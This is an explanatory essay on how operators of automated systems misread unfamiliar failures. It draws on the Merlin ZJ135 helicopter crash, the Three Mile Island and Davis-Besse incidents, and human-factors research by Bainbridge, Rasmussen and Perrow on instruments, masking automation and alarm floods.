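# How Operators Misread Unfamiliar Failures and Make Them Worse

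## What operators do when an automated system fails

Power stations, airliners, electricity grids and large computer services run automatically most of the time. Control equipment keeps the temperature, altitude or voltage where it should be, while operators supervise the running system and can intervene. An operator might be a pilot, a control-room technician, a grid controller or an engineer on call. Occasionally the system fails in a way the operator has neither experienced nor trained for, and the operator has to work out what has gone wrong, often quickly. Sometimes operators settle on a wrong explanation within seconds, act on it, and do more harm than the fault alone would have done.

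Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying this pattern seriously after 1979, when operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back emergency cooling to a reactor that was losing water. In an unusually clear recent case, a small part broke on a Royal Navy helicopter in 2024, the crew misread the result, and the helicopter was in the sea three minutes later.

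### The loss of Merlin ZJ135

The Merlin helicopter has three engines, which drive one main rotor through a shared gearbox. On the night of 4 September 2024, a Merlin Mk4 (serial number ZJ135) was practising deck landings with the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth, about 25 nautical miles south of Lyme Regis in the English Channel. The Defence Safety Authority, which investigates serious accidents in the British armed forces, held a service inquiry into the loss of the aircraft. Such inquiries aim to establish how a death or serious injury happened and to find changes to procedures or equipment that would prevent another (Ministry of Defence, *Service Inquiry (SI)*, 2013). Two news summaries of the inquiry's 152-page report, UKNIP's *Royal Navy pilot killed after helicopter crew mistakenly switched off two working* and LBC's *Royal Navy pilot, 31, died in helicopter crash*, agree on the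 main sequence of events.

A rubber diaphragm broke in the high-pressure fuel pump assembly of the No. 2 engine, and the engine began to produce too much power. The automatic control system, working as designed, reduced power on the other two engines, No. 1 and No. 3. Warnings appeared in the cockpit, but the crew had no indication of which engine was at fault. They saw that power had dropped on No. 1 and No. 3 and concluded that those two had failed.

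Lieutenant Rhodri Leyshon, who was flying, said three times within 21 seconds that the helicopter was on one engine. No one formally challenged him. The aircraft commander sent a Mayday call reporting a double engine failure. The crew began to manoeuvre towards the carrier for a running landing, in which a helicopter touches down while moving forward, which takes less power than hovering. Investigators concluded that this landing would "almost certainly" have succeeded.

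Seventy seconds into the emergency, the commander raised the idea of shutting down the two engines the crew believed had failed. According to LBC, each crew member was working on a separate issue without taking in what the others knew. The switches for No. 1 and No. 3 were then moved directly from FLIGHT to OFF. Merlin procedures require a second crew member to confirm any such movement of a flight-critical switch, but the inquiry found that nobody had done so.

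ZJ135 now depended on its one faulty engine. While the two healthy engines ran, the control system could offset the excess power from No. 2 by reducing theirs, but with both switched off, it presumably had nothing left to reduce. No. 2 reached its overspeed limit and shut down automatically. The crew tried to restart the engines and failed. Three minutes after the diaphragm broke, the helicopter hit the sea at around 62 knots, descending at almost 2,000 feet a minute. The commander and the aircrewman got out, but Leyshon, who was 31, was seriously injured and could not. Rescuers took almost two hours to recover him.

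The misdiagnosis explains why ZJ135 came down, but other failures came before and after it. UKNIP reports that an engineering procedure introduced by the manufacturer Safran in 2020 had weakened the diaphragm, and that inspections found potentially dangerous damage in 10 of 117 suspect diaphragms. Mondaq's *Defence Safety Authority Report Into Merlin Mk4 Crash Identifies Chain Of Failures*, a statement from the law firm that represents Leyshon's family, adds that the procedure was meant to fix a separate manufacturing defect. The firm is an interested party, but its account of the diaphragm fits the news summaries. After the impact, the forward flotation bags did not operate and Leyshon's life jacket failed to inflate. The inquiry's 44 recommendations range from engine maintenance and cockpit warnings to pilot training and rescue equipment.

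### From signals to harm

Two different faults would have given the crew roughly the same readings. If two engines fail on a three-engined helicopter, the control system normally raises the power of the third, and the crew sees two engines low and one high. If one engine instead runs away to high power, the control system lowers the other two, and the crew sees the same pattern. To tell the faults apart, a pilot needs another reading, possibly rotor speed, which tends to sag when engines fail and rise when one delivers too much power. Pilots are also biased towards the first explanation, because they have heard about and rehearsed loss of engine power since basic training.

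The accident can serve as a pattern for others. It has six links:

1. Signals reach the operator that are true but fit more than one fault.
2. A first explanation forms, usually the familiar one.
3. The explanation persists. On ZJ135 it hardened within half a minute from one pilot's remark into the premise of a Mayday call.
4. Time is short, or seems to be, so nobody goes back to check.
5. The operator takes an action that is sensible if the explanation is right.
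6. The action does harm because the explanation is wrong.

A change at any of these points would probably have saved the helicopter. It might have been enough for a warning to identify No. 2, for a crew member to ask what else could make two engines drop at once, or for the crew to leave the switches alone until they had landed.

For the first 70 seconds the crew had the wrong explanation but did the right thing. Heading for the carrier and making a running landing was a good plan whether two engines had failed or one had run away. The wrong explanation became lethal when the crew shut down No. 1 and No. 3, which made sense only if two engines had failed. If the investigators are right about the landing, nothing forced the crew to do this at that point.

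Accidents do not always follow these steps in order. Sometimes operators act before they have an explanation they could put into words. Before Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, for instance, one pilot pulled the nose up within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, and investigators could only suggest what he was thinking.

### Mental models, slips and misdiagnoses

An operator cannot see inside a fuel pump or a reactor vessel, so he or she relies on a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and what state it is in now. The concept goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, who suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before they take them. An operator may misunderstand how the system works in general, or may understand it well and still be mistaken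 about its present state. The ZJ135 crew were certainly mistaken about the present state, but it is harder to say whether they also understood too little about how the control system trades power between engines. The answer affects the remedy, since better displays help operators who misjudge the system's state, while those who misunderstand how it works need better teaching.

A misdiagnosis is a wrong explanation of what has failed. It differs from a slip, in which the operator has the right explanation but uses the wrong control by accident. The crew switched off No. 1 and No. 3 as they intended, so this was not a slip, although LBC's headline, which put the words "accidentally turned off engines" in quotation marks, makes it sound like one.

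The distinction between a slip and a misdiagnosis matters in practice. Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, worked it out in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), and James Reason, a British psychologist, built on it in *Human Error* (1990). People tend to catch their own slips because they notice that the result differs from what they intended. After a misdiagnosis, the result looks as intended, at least at first. Designers can prevent many slips with guards over switches, distinctive shapes and wider spacing, but none of these would have helped ZJ135. A second person who checks that the hand is on the correct switch will stop a slip, but will stop a misdiagnosis only if he or she doubts it, and nobody on ZJ135 had voiced a doubt. The confirmation that the crew omitted might have given them a few seconds to think, but the second person might equally have confirmed the switch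 at once.

A second pair of terms describes what the operator does to the system, whatever the reason. An error of commission is an action that makes the system's state worse, and an omission is a needed action that nobody takes. One accident can contain both. Switching off two working engines was an error of commission, and the skipped confirmation just before it was an omission. The terms come from human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people will fail at a task. Its early practitioners, who worked mostly on nuclear plants, found omissions much easier to count because an analyst can take a written procedure and estimate the chance that someone will miss each step. There is no comparable list of the unhelpful things that a person with a wrong theory might do.

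### When the wrong rule fits

Jens Rasmussen's 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* helps show why trained people reach for a wrong explanation so fast. Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, had studied technicians and plant operators at work, and he described three levels at which people control a system.

At the skill-based level, people act smoothly with little conscious attention. A pilot holding a helicopter in a hover makes constant small corrections and could not list them afterwards. At the rule-based level, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as "if this light comes on, carry out that drill". The rule may come from a manual, an instructor or experience. At the knowledge-based level, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works, form a hypothesis, predict what would follow from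 it and test the prediction. This reasoning is slow and laborious, and it easily overloads people.

Rasmussen also pointed out that operators can use the same instrument reading in different ways. A low engine reading can prompt an operator to run through a practiced procedure, or it can serve as evidence to reason from. The use depends on how the operator approaches the reading, not on the instrument.

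Operators facing an unfamiliar failure often do not go straight to the knowledge-based level, because they do not know that it is unfamiliar. Reason argued that people strongly prefer matching patterns to working things out, and that they will apply a rule which has served them well whenever the situation looks roughly right for it. ZJ135 can be read in this way. The crew needed to reason about how one engine's surplus would appear on the readings of the other two. Instead, they recognised a double engine failure, for which they had a name, a radio call and a landing technique ready. They probably did little reasoning about the cause. This is an inference, since Rasmussen's levels describe thinking that no flight recorder captures, but it explains the speed and confidence of the crew's three statements in 21 seconds better than the idea that they reasoned badly.

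### Bainbridge's ironies

Rasmussen's scheme does not explain why operators lack the knowledge they need at the worst moment. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave an answer in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper that is still a standard reference in the field. She reasoned from industrial practice and the psychology of skill rather than from a new experiment. She was thinking mainly of process plants but included some examples from flying.

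Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes two ironies in how designers treat operators. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can. The first irony is that designers also make errors, which cause problems in operation. The second, deeper irony is that the operator is left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to form a coherent job for a person, and they include handling the rare and poorly understood failures.

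Automation leaves operators mostly with monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that it makes people worse at both. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may be clumsy at the controls. Knowledge decays too, because people quickly recall only what they recall often, and because they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need time to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time.

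Laboratory studies of vigilance have found that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens on it. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but someone must still notice when the alarm is faulty.

Bainbridge thought training was necessary but limited. Instructors can use a simulator to rehearse only the faults that somebody has anticipated and understands well enough to program. Written procedures also cover only anticipated faults. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover the problem. She concluded that the systems that need human intervention least often may be those whose operators need the most training, which could disappoint anyone who hopes to save money by automating.

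SKYbrary's *Airplane Turbofan Engine Operation and Malfunctions*, a training text for airline crews, says that many flight crews have felt unprepared to diagnose engine malfunctions because modern jet engines rarely malfunction and simulators reproduce the malfunctions imperfectly. The text concerns airliners, but a helicopter crew would face the same difficulty with an engine that fails by delivering too much power.

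The ZJ135 inquiry only partly supports Bainbridge. It found that both pilots needed to regain their currency in deck landings, that the commander was not current in deck landings with night-vision equipment, and that the crew's collective "skill fade" had very likely undermined their response. Their skills had decayed through lack of practice, as she described, but because they had flown too few sorties of a particular kind, not because automation had taken over the task.

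Bainbridge's argument explains why operators are likely to be badly prepared when automation fails. It does not show that they will usually make things worse, let alone that automation does more harm than good, since a system that fails very rarely may be safer overall even if people handle its failures poorly. Bainbridge made neither claim, and much of her paper is about how to support operators better.

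### Perrow's account of the system

Bainbridge traced the difficulty to the operator's job, but the American sociologist Charles Perrow traced it to the structure of the system. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of Three Mile Island, argues that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in some technologies, however careful people are. He called them "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, though he accepted that they are rare.

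Two properties have to come together, one of which Perrow calls interactive complexity. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned or expected, and that the people in charge either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Typical sources are components that serve two purposes, feedback loops, and indirect measurements. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a stoppage at one station has obvious effects on the next.

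The other property is tight coupling, meaning little slack between an event and its consequences. Processes cannot wait, steps must happen in a fixed order, and operators can improvise few substitutes. Perrow classifies a university as complex but loosely coupled. A decision in one department can have odd effects elsewhere, but they arrive slowly and people can correct them. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine in incomprehensible ways, and the consequences arrive before anyone has understood what is happening.

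This creates a dilemma that operators cannot resolve by being more careful. In a complex system, they need the freedom to investigate on the spot, because no one can write procedures in advance for unexpected interactions. But if the system is also tightly coupled, there is no time to investigate, so they need to respond immediately and without question, as they were drilled to do. Perrow thought an organisation could not do both at once, so he recommended abandoning some technologies, including nuclear power.

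Critics have raised two objections to Perrow's theory. In the 1980s and 1990s, Berkeley researchers studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. These organisations kept a strict hierarchy for routine work, but shifted authority to whoever knew most when the pace rose. Others, including the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, objected that complexity and coupling have no agreed measure, so an analyst who already knows about an accident can always find plenty of both. The second objection is more damaging for anyone who wants to predict accidents, but the two terms remain useful for describing what operators face.

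ZJ135 shows both the use and the limits of Perrow's concepts. A fault in one engine appeared as a change in the other two, which is a small example of interactive complexity. However, a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense requires several failures that combine in an unforeseen way, and here a single part had broken while the control system worked as intended. The coupling was also looser than it must have felt. If the investigators' judgement of the running landing is sound, the crew had enough slack to reach the ship with all three engines running, and the shutdown used up that slack. Tightness of coupling therefore depends partly on what operators do, and an irreversible action (one that they cannot undo in the time that remains) can remove their margin for error.

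### Sabotage, negligence and failures to act

Some disasters look like these cases but have different causes. A saboteur understands the system and intends the harm, as did the co-pilot who flew a Germanwings airliner into the French Alps in 2015. Better displays or more time to think would not prevent sabotage.

Negligence can be hard to distinguish from misreading. Reason separated errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. A maintenance worker who signs for an inspection he or she has not done is committing a violation, not misreading the state of the machine. The crew of ZJ135 departed from procedure when they missed a cross-check, but the wording of a rule is not enough to establish whether a crew ignored it or lost track of it under a heavy workload. Courts and disciplinary boards have to decide whether someone fell below the standard that others could expect,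 but a finding of blame does not explain why a harmful action looked right to the person who took it.

Operators sometimes fail to act because another problem has their attention. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were so busy with a landing-gear light that had not come on that they didn't notice the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude until the aircraft was almost on the ground. It crashed in the Everglades. A safeguard against intervening too late, as this crew did, can make operators more likely to intervene too soon, as the crew of ZJ135 did, and vice versa.

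## How instruments and automation hide the real fault

The Merlin crew had accurate readings that fitted two different faults. The operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 were worse off, because the two readings they relied on most were misleading. A lamp indicated that an open valve was closed, and a gauge indicated that the plant had too much water when it was losing water fast. Official inquiries later reconstructed, almost minute by minute, what the operators could see and how they interpreted it.

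### The reactor and its pressurizer

Three Mile Island Unit 2, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurised water reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox. This type of plant circulates water in two separate loops. In the primary loop, pumps push water through the reactor core, where it picks up heat, and on to the steam generators, where the heat passes through thin metal tubes into the water of the secondary loop. The secondary water boils, the steam drives a turbine, and feedwater pumps return the condensed water to the steam generators. Primary water leaves the core at around 600°F (315°C) and stays liquid only because the plant holds it at about 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

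The pressurizer controls that pressure. It is a tall tank, connected to the primary loop by a pipe at the bottom, with water in its lower part and steam above. Electric heaters raise the pressure by boiling some of the water, and a spray of cooler water lowers it by condensing some of the steam. If the pressure rises too fast for the spray, a relief valve at the top opens and lets steam out to a drain tank. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can close off its line with a block valve.

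Operators also used the water level in the pressurizer to infer the level in the core. Plants of this type typically had no gauge for the core level, according to *Managing Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (Hamilton, 1980), a working paper for an international research institute near Vienna. Operators reasoned that if there was water in the pressurizer, the loop that fed it must be full.

The operators had learned to fear letting the pressurizer fill completely with water, which is called "going solid". Water hardly compresses, so without a cushion of steam in the tank, a small change in temperature or volume makes the pressure swing violently and can break a pipe.

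### The first five minutes

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 was running at 97 per cent of full power. Operators had spent about eleven hours trying to free a blocked pipe in the equipment that purifies the feedwater, using compressed air from the supply that also worked some of the plant's valves. According to *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective*, a set of accident analyses by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), moisture got into the air supply, valves closed and the feedwater stopped. This kind of trouble was familiar. In *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a minute-by-minute account for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2016) counts twelve earlier shutdowns of Unit 2 caused by its feedwater system.

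The turbine shut down at once. With no feedwater, the steam generators stopped drawing heat from the primary loop, and its pressure rose. After about four seconds the relief valve opened, as intended. After nine seconds the reactor shut itself down, leaving only decay heat, which radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction stops. By 13 seconds the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. In Hamilton's chronology, this is the first thing that did not go as the designers expected.

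The control panel's lamp for the relief valve was wired to show the electrical signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. When the signal to open ended, the lamp indicated a closed valve whether or not the valve had actually closed, and nobody in the control room had reason to doubt it.

The operators had a second, real fault to deal with. The emergency feedwater pumps had started, but two valves in their pipes were shut, probably since maintenance two days before, and tags hanging on the panel covered the lights that would have shown they were closed. The operators found the valves after eight minutes and opened them. The fault took up their attention during the minutes that mattered most, though Hamilton judges that it did not make the accident substantially worse.

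Two minutes in, the primary pressure had dropped to 1,640 psi, and high-pressure injection, an emergency system that pumps cold water into the primary loop, started automatically. By four minutes and 40 seconds, the pressure was down to about 1,400 psi, but the pressurizer level had reached 363 inches, about 90 per cent on the gauge, and was still rising. Under one procedure, the operators were not to let the level exceed 400 inches. To keep the pressurizer from filling completely with water, they switched off one injection pump and throttled the other until it delivered very little. They also increased the letdown flow, which drains water from the primary loop to storage tanks.

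Accounts differ on how fast water escaped through the relief valve. Lochbaum puts the flow at 700 gallons a minute, while the inquiry that the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led for the NRC put it at about 220. The lower figure fits better with Hamilton's report that about 32,000 gallons spilled from the drain tank in the first 160 minutes, an average of 200 gallons a minute.

The injection pumps could have supplied water faster than either leak drained it. *The Need for Change*, the October 1979 report of the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, describes the pumps as delivering about 1,000 gallons a minute until the operators cut them back to less than 100. The commission concluded that Three Mile Island would have been a "relatively insignificant incident" if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling running through the early stages. The relief valve would still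 have been stuck, and water would still have ended up on the floor of the reactor building, but the core would have stayed covered even if nobody had diagnosed the fault.

### Why the level rose while the water drained

The pressurizer gauge was working, but it misled the operators. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops. At 2,200 psi it boils at about 650°F, so primary water at 600°F stays liquid, but at 1,300 psi it boils at about 577°F. As steam escaped through the relief valve, the pressure in the loop kept falling until hot water in the reactor and its pipes began to boil.

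Steam at that pressure takes up about fifteen times as much room as the water it came from. The growing pockets of steam pushed water out of the loop and up the connecting pipe into the pressurizer, and the opening at the top of the pressurizer also drew water up. So the pressurizer really was filling, but with water the core needed.

A leak from almost anywhere else, such as a water-filled pipe, would have lowered pressure and pressurizer level together, as the operators expected. Only a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer lowers the pressure without lowering the level, because it pulls water towards the gauge. According to the NRC analysis, the operators had no training in leaks through the relief valve, where the usual sign of a small leak is reversed, and the loss-of-coolant procedures gave no direct guidance on them.

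Falling pressure with a rising level was therefore the clue. An operator who looked up the boiling point at that pressure and compared it with the water temperature would have found that the loop was boiling. According to the NRC analysis, even the pressure alone would have shown this to an operator who attended to it. But operators would have had reason to make the comparison only if they already suspected that there could be steam outside the pressurizer, and apparently they did not.

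### Two hours of contrary readings

Over the next two hours, many signs appeared that the plant was losing water. The table follows Lochbaum's timeline and adds some details from the NRC analysis.

| Minutes after the start | What the operators could observe | What they made of it | What it meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Pressure dropped in the drain tank | They noticed, but drew no conclusion | The tank had overfilled and burst |
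| 25, 40 and 80 | The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening | The valve was still open |
| 32 | Temperature sensors at the core outlet read above 700°F | Faulty sensors | Overheating, if the sensors were right |
| 38 | Pumps had been clearing water from the reactor building for about half an hour | They switched the pumps off because the receiving tanks were nearly full | Primary water was flooding the building |
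| 39 | Neutron detectors outside the reactor showed a rising count | They had no explanation | Less water stood between the core and the detectors |
| 45 | Radiation rose in the letdown water | Oversensitive instruments | Probably early trouble in the core |
| 73 and 101 | The main coolant pumps shook and drew an unsteady current | A danger to the pumps, so they stopped them | The pumps were moving steam mixed with water |
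| 114 | Water leaving the reactor appeared abnormally hot | They had no explanation | The core was giving off superheated steam |

Most of these explanations were reasonable individually. The relief valve had a history of leaking, so the pipe behind it ran hot even on a normal day, and a hot pipe proved little. By Lochbaum's own timeline, the water took about two hours to fall below the top of the core, so there was no obvious reason for the sensors to read above 700°F at 32 minutes, and the operators may have been right to distrust them. Later in the morning, similar high readings were accurate, but the operators still blamed faulty instruments.

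The NRC analysis notes that many useful indications were on panels the operators could not see from where they normally worked. Lochbaum concludes that the operators had too little information. The NRC's list makes that hard to accept in full, since people in the control room knew about the pressure, the hot pipe, the water in the building and the shaking pumps. They did not understand that the pressurizer could be full while the reactor was emptying.

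Stopping the coolant pumps did more damage than it appeared to. While the pumps ran, they forced a froth of steam and water through the core, which still carried heat away. When the last two stopped, an hour and 41 minutes into the accident, the steam and water separated. The water settled low in the reactor, and steam blocked the natural circulation that the operators were counting on. The top of the core was soon dry. Fuel temperatures passed 2,500°F, and the metal tubes that held the fuel reacted with steam to produce hydrogen.

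People arriving for the day shift had not spent two hours working from the first explanation. One of them, the shift supervisor Brian Mehler, is usually credited with closing the block valve. According to the NRC's log, someone in the control room asked at 6:18 for another reading of the temperature in the relief-valve pipe. It was still high. Four minutes later the block valve was shut, ending a leak that had lasted about two hours and 20 minutes.

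The operators had wrongly believed that the relief valve was closed and that the core was covered. The newcomer's check disproved only the first belief, and the lost water still had to be replaced. According to the NRC's log, the operators started extra injection by hand at 7:20, an hour after the leak stopped, but according to its summary, they made no attempt to restore injection until 8:17. By then much of the damage was done. At its lowest, the water stood about three feet above the bottom of the fuel.

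### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the same thing had begun to happen at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of the same make. A false signal in a safety system closed a feedwater valve, which cut off the water supply to one steam generator. The pressurizer's relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, according to NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. Within six minutes the primary water had reached its boiling point, and the pressurizer gauge went to its maximum. According to another NRC record, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes.

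Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, recalls in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014) that his crew also turned off high-pressure injection early because the pressurizer level was rising. Five licensed operators took part in the decision or went along with it. After 20 to 25 minutes, depending on the account, Derivan realised that the relief valve was stuck open, and the crew closed the block valve. By then they knew why the gauge was off its scale, but the high level and their training still made them reluctant to restart injection.

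Davis-Besse escaped damage partly because its crew found the valve nearly two hours sooner than the crew at Three Mile Island did. The reactor had also been running at only about 9 per cent of full power, so the fuel was producing much less decay heat and the water boiled away more slowly.

That November, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, noted in a memo that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection when the level recovered, without regard to the pressure, and he suggested guidelines for operators. Derivan, who read the full exchange decades later, finds the memo too tentative. Kelly asked his superiors for their "thoughts" rather than a decision, and he did not explain that the level had risen because the loop was boiling. Another engineer, Walters, checked with the company's training department and replied nine days later that the operators had done what their training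 required. Both he and the department assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak.

In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a more senior engineer at the company, warned that the same mistake at a reactor running at high power could uncover the core, and he asked for new instructions to operators. The Kemeny Commission found that none had gone out by the time of the accident, 13 months later.

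The plant's own report on the event did not warn of the problem either. Derivan recalls that the NRC's regional office objected because the report did not call stopping injection an error. Its main author had been in the control room that night and, having had the same training as everyone else, believed it was not an error. The people best placed to warn others therefore did not realise that a warning was needed.

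Derivan argues that the operators' training was right for most leaks but wrong for a leak from the steam space, which he says neither Babcock & Wilcox nor its competitor Westinghouse had properly understood. Operators learned never to let injection fill the pressurizer, and they could fail a certification exam for breaking the rule. The rule made sense for a leak from a water-filled pipe. He compares the operators to drivers who practise skids on a simulator wrongly programmed for ice and are then blamed for steering as they were taught. Bainbridge's warning that instructors can rehearse only the faults they understand applies especially here, because their training rewarded the harmful response.

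The NRC analysis puts more emphasis on the operators' background. They had come from the US Navy's reactor programme, where going solid was a major worry, and the training at Three Mile Island had not changed that. The two explanations are compatible. Crews at two plants made the same choice, but this does not decide between the explanations, because many civilian operators of the period had served in the Navy. The Walters memo is stronger evidence for Derivan's explanation, since it shows the manufacturer defending the action after seeing its consequences. Derivan has an interest in the matter because he made the same decision himself, but here he is relying on a document rather than his memory.

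He also believes, with less support, that the official inquiries understood the manufacturer's part and deliberately played it down, because a lawsuit was coming and because nobody wanted to ask what else the industry had misunderstood. He calls this speculation in places and offers no document for it. The NRC, at least, said openly in its later analysis that the industry had failed to recognise the importance of small leaks.

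### Lamps that follow the command

Three Mile Island combined several kinds of misleading evidence that also occur separately. One was the relief-valve lamp, which showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. A control switch usually sends a signal to an actuator, which moves the valve. A designer can connect the lamp to the signal, the actuator or the valve, and the signal is the easiest to tap. A lamp connected to the signal is accurate as long as the valve responds. If the valve sticks, the lamp still shows the commanded position, and the operator reads it as the actual position.

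A sensor on the valve itself can help operators find a fault much faster. When a relief valve stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland in 1974, the crew found it within about three minutes. A reader commenting on Devanney's nuclear-power blog, citing the Rogovin report, says this was because a mechanical indicator in the control room showed the valve's real position. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

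The American industry already knew about false valve indications when a smaller incident occurred in December 1991 at Crystal River Unit 3 in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The valve that sprays cool water into the pressurizer failed to close fully, but its panel lights showed it closed. According to the NRC analysis, the briefing at the start of the shift had mentioned trouble with that indicator. Pressure fell, and the crew, who thought the primary water was cooling and shrinking, raised the reactor's power to warm it. The reactor then shut down automatically. As pressure kept falling, operators bypassed the emergency injection system for six minutes, until supervisors told them to restore it. Injection started, but the crew soon stopped it for fear of overfilling the pressurizer, then later restarted it. Pressure stopped falling after the crew closed another valve in the spray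 line, which a supervisor had suggested because it might help.

### Quantities that nobody measures

Many displays show a quantity that no sensor measures directly. The instrument measures something else and relies on a relation between the two that holds in normal operation. An unfamiliar failure can break that relation while the display keeps showing plausible numbers. The water level in the core at Three Mile Island was one such quantity.

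An aircraft's airspeed indicator compares the pressure of the oncoming air, which enters a forward-facing tube called a pitot tube, with the pressure of the still air around the aircraft. In December 1974 a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 took off from New York with only its three crew on board and its pitot heaters off. Ice blocked the tubes and trapped air in them at a fixed pressure. As the aircraft climbed, the outside pressure fell, so the indicated speed rose even though the aircraft was slowing down. The crew raised the nose to reduce the speed. The 727 stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift, and the crash killed all three. As with the pressurizer, the reading moved in the opposite direction to the true value and prompted a response that made the problem worse. The stall warning on Air France 447 had a related flaw, because it stopped when the measured speed became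 too low for the computers to treat as valid.

### Automation that makes up for the fault

Masking happens when automation compensates for a fault and so hides its signs or makes them appear in the wrong place. An automatic controller holds a quantity, such as heading or temperature, at a target value. If a fault pushes that quantity off target, the controller corrects it, and operators see the reading hardly move. The evidence of the fault is in how much the controller is correcting, which few displays make obvious. This can continue until the controller reaches its limit, when the fault seems to appear suddenly and already severe.

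A China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific on 19 February 1985 when its outer right engine lost power. The thrust from the remaining engines turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot, which could not use the rudder, held the wings close to level by turning the control wheel further and further left. The crew concentrated on the engine and their falling speed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, he also removed its correction. The aircraft rolled over to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before the pilots regained control. Two people were seriously hurt, and the crew landed in San Francisco.

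When automation masks a fault, taking over from it is itself dangerous, because the system is already out of balance and the operator removes the only thing holding it steady. Masking can also make the symptom appear in a healthy part, as it did on the Merlin.

Donald Norman discussed the 747 in a 1990 paper, *The 'Problem' with Automation*. He argued that the fault was the autopilot's silence, not its flying the plane. A human co-pilot who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably have mentioned it. Norman's argument is persuasive for faults that develop over minutes, but it helps less when a controller reaches its limit within a second or two, because a remark would come too late.

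### Alarm floods

Engineers usually set each alarm separately, choosing the value at which one quantity deserves attention. A serious fault disturbs dozens of quantities at once, so dozens or hundreds of alarms go off together. Most of them signal consequences of the fault, and the order in which they appear may not reveal its cause. The operator has to silence each alarm to make room for the next, and stops reading them when they come too fast. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Kemeny Commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information.

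The standard example from the process industries is the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales on 24 July 1994. Lightning upset the plant that morning. A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid filled vessels it should have passed through. About five hours later a pipe failed and the escaping vapour exploded. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, found that the two operators on duty had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. The designers had given a high priority to 87 per cent of the system's roughly 2,000 alarms, so the operators could not use the priorities to decide which alarms to deal with first.

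Guidance from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, suggests that an operator can cope with about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. This number is a rule of thumb, because some alarms need only a glance and others need a decision. But Milford Haven had about twenty times that number, a gap too large for any plausible adjustment to close.

### Displays that run out of range or run late

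An instrument covers the range its designers thought likely, and serious failures tend to go beyond it. Some displays then stay at their highest value, which looks like a measurement even though the true value may be higher. Others print an error code, which makes the sensor seem broken. At Three Mile Island, the temperature display for water leaving the reactor stopped at about 620°F, just when operators most needed to know how much hotter the water was.

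A gauge can also keep moving when the level is beyond its range. In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a 170-foot tower during startup. Its level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet or so. Once liquid covered the sensor completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density, not its depth. As the liquid warmed, it became less dense and the reading slowly fell. The display showed about eight feet when the true level was about 158 feet, as the US Chemical Safety Board later calculated. Liquid overflowed, the vapour ignited and 15 people died.

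Accurate information can also mislead operators if it arrives late. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island could not keep up with the alarms, and the Kemeny Commission found that at one point it was printing them more than two and a half hours late. An operator who consulted it then was reading about the plant's earlier condition, not its current one.

Sometimes a single fault disturbs the plant and damages the instruments at the same time. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10* describes an event at an American plant in 1980, less than a year after Three Mile Island, in which a power supply for the control room's instruments failed. Losing one voltage changed the state of the monitoring circuits, which opened the pressurizer's relief and spray valves. Losing another stopped the relief valve's circuit from resetting when the pressure fell, so the valve stayed open. Much of the control room's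 display went dead, and conditions in the plant were changing so fast that the operators did not know whether to believe the instruments that still worked.

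## How a first explanation forms and survives contrary evidence

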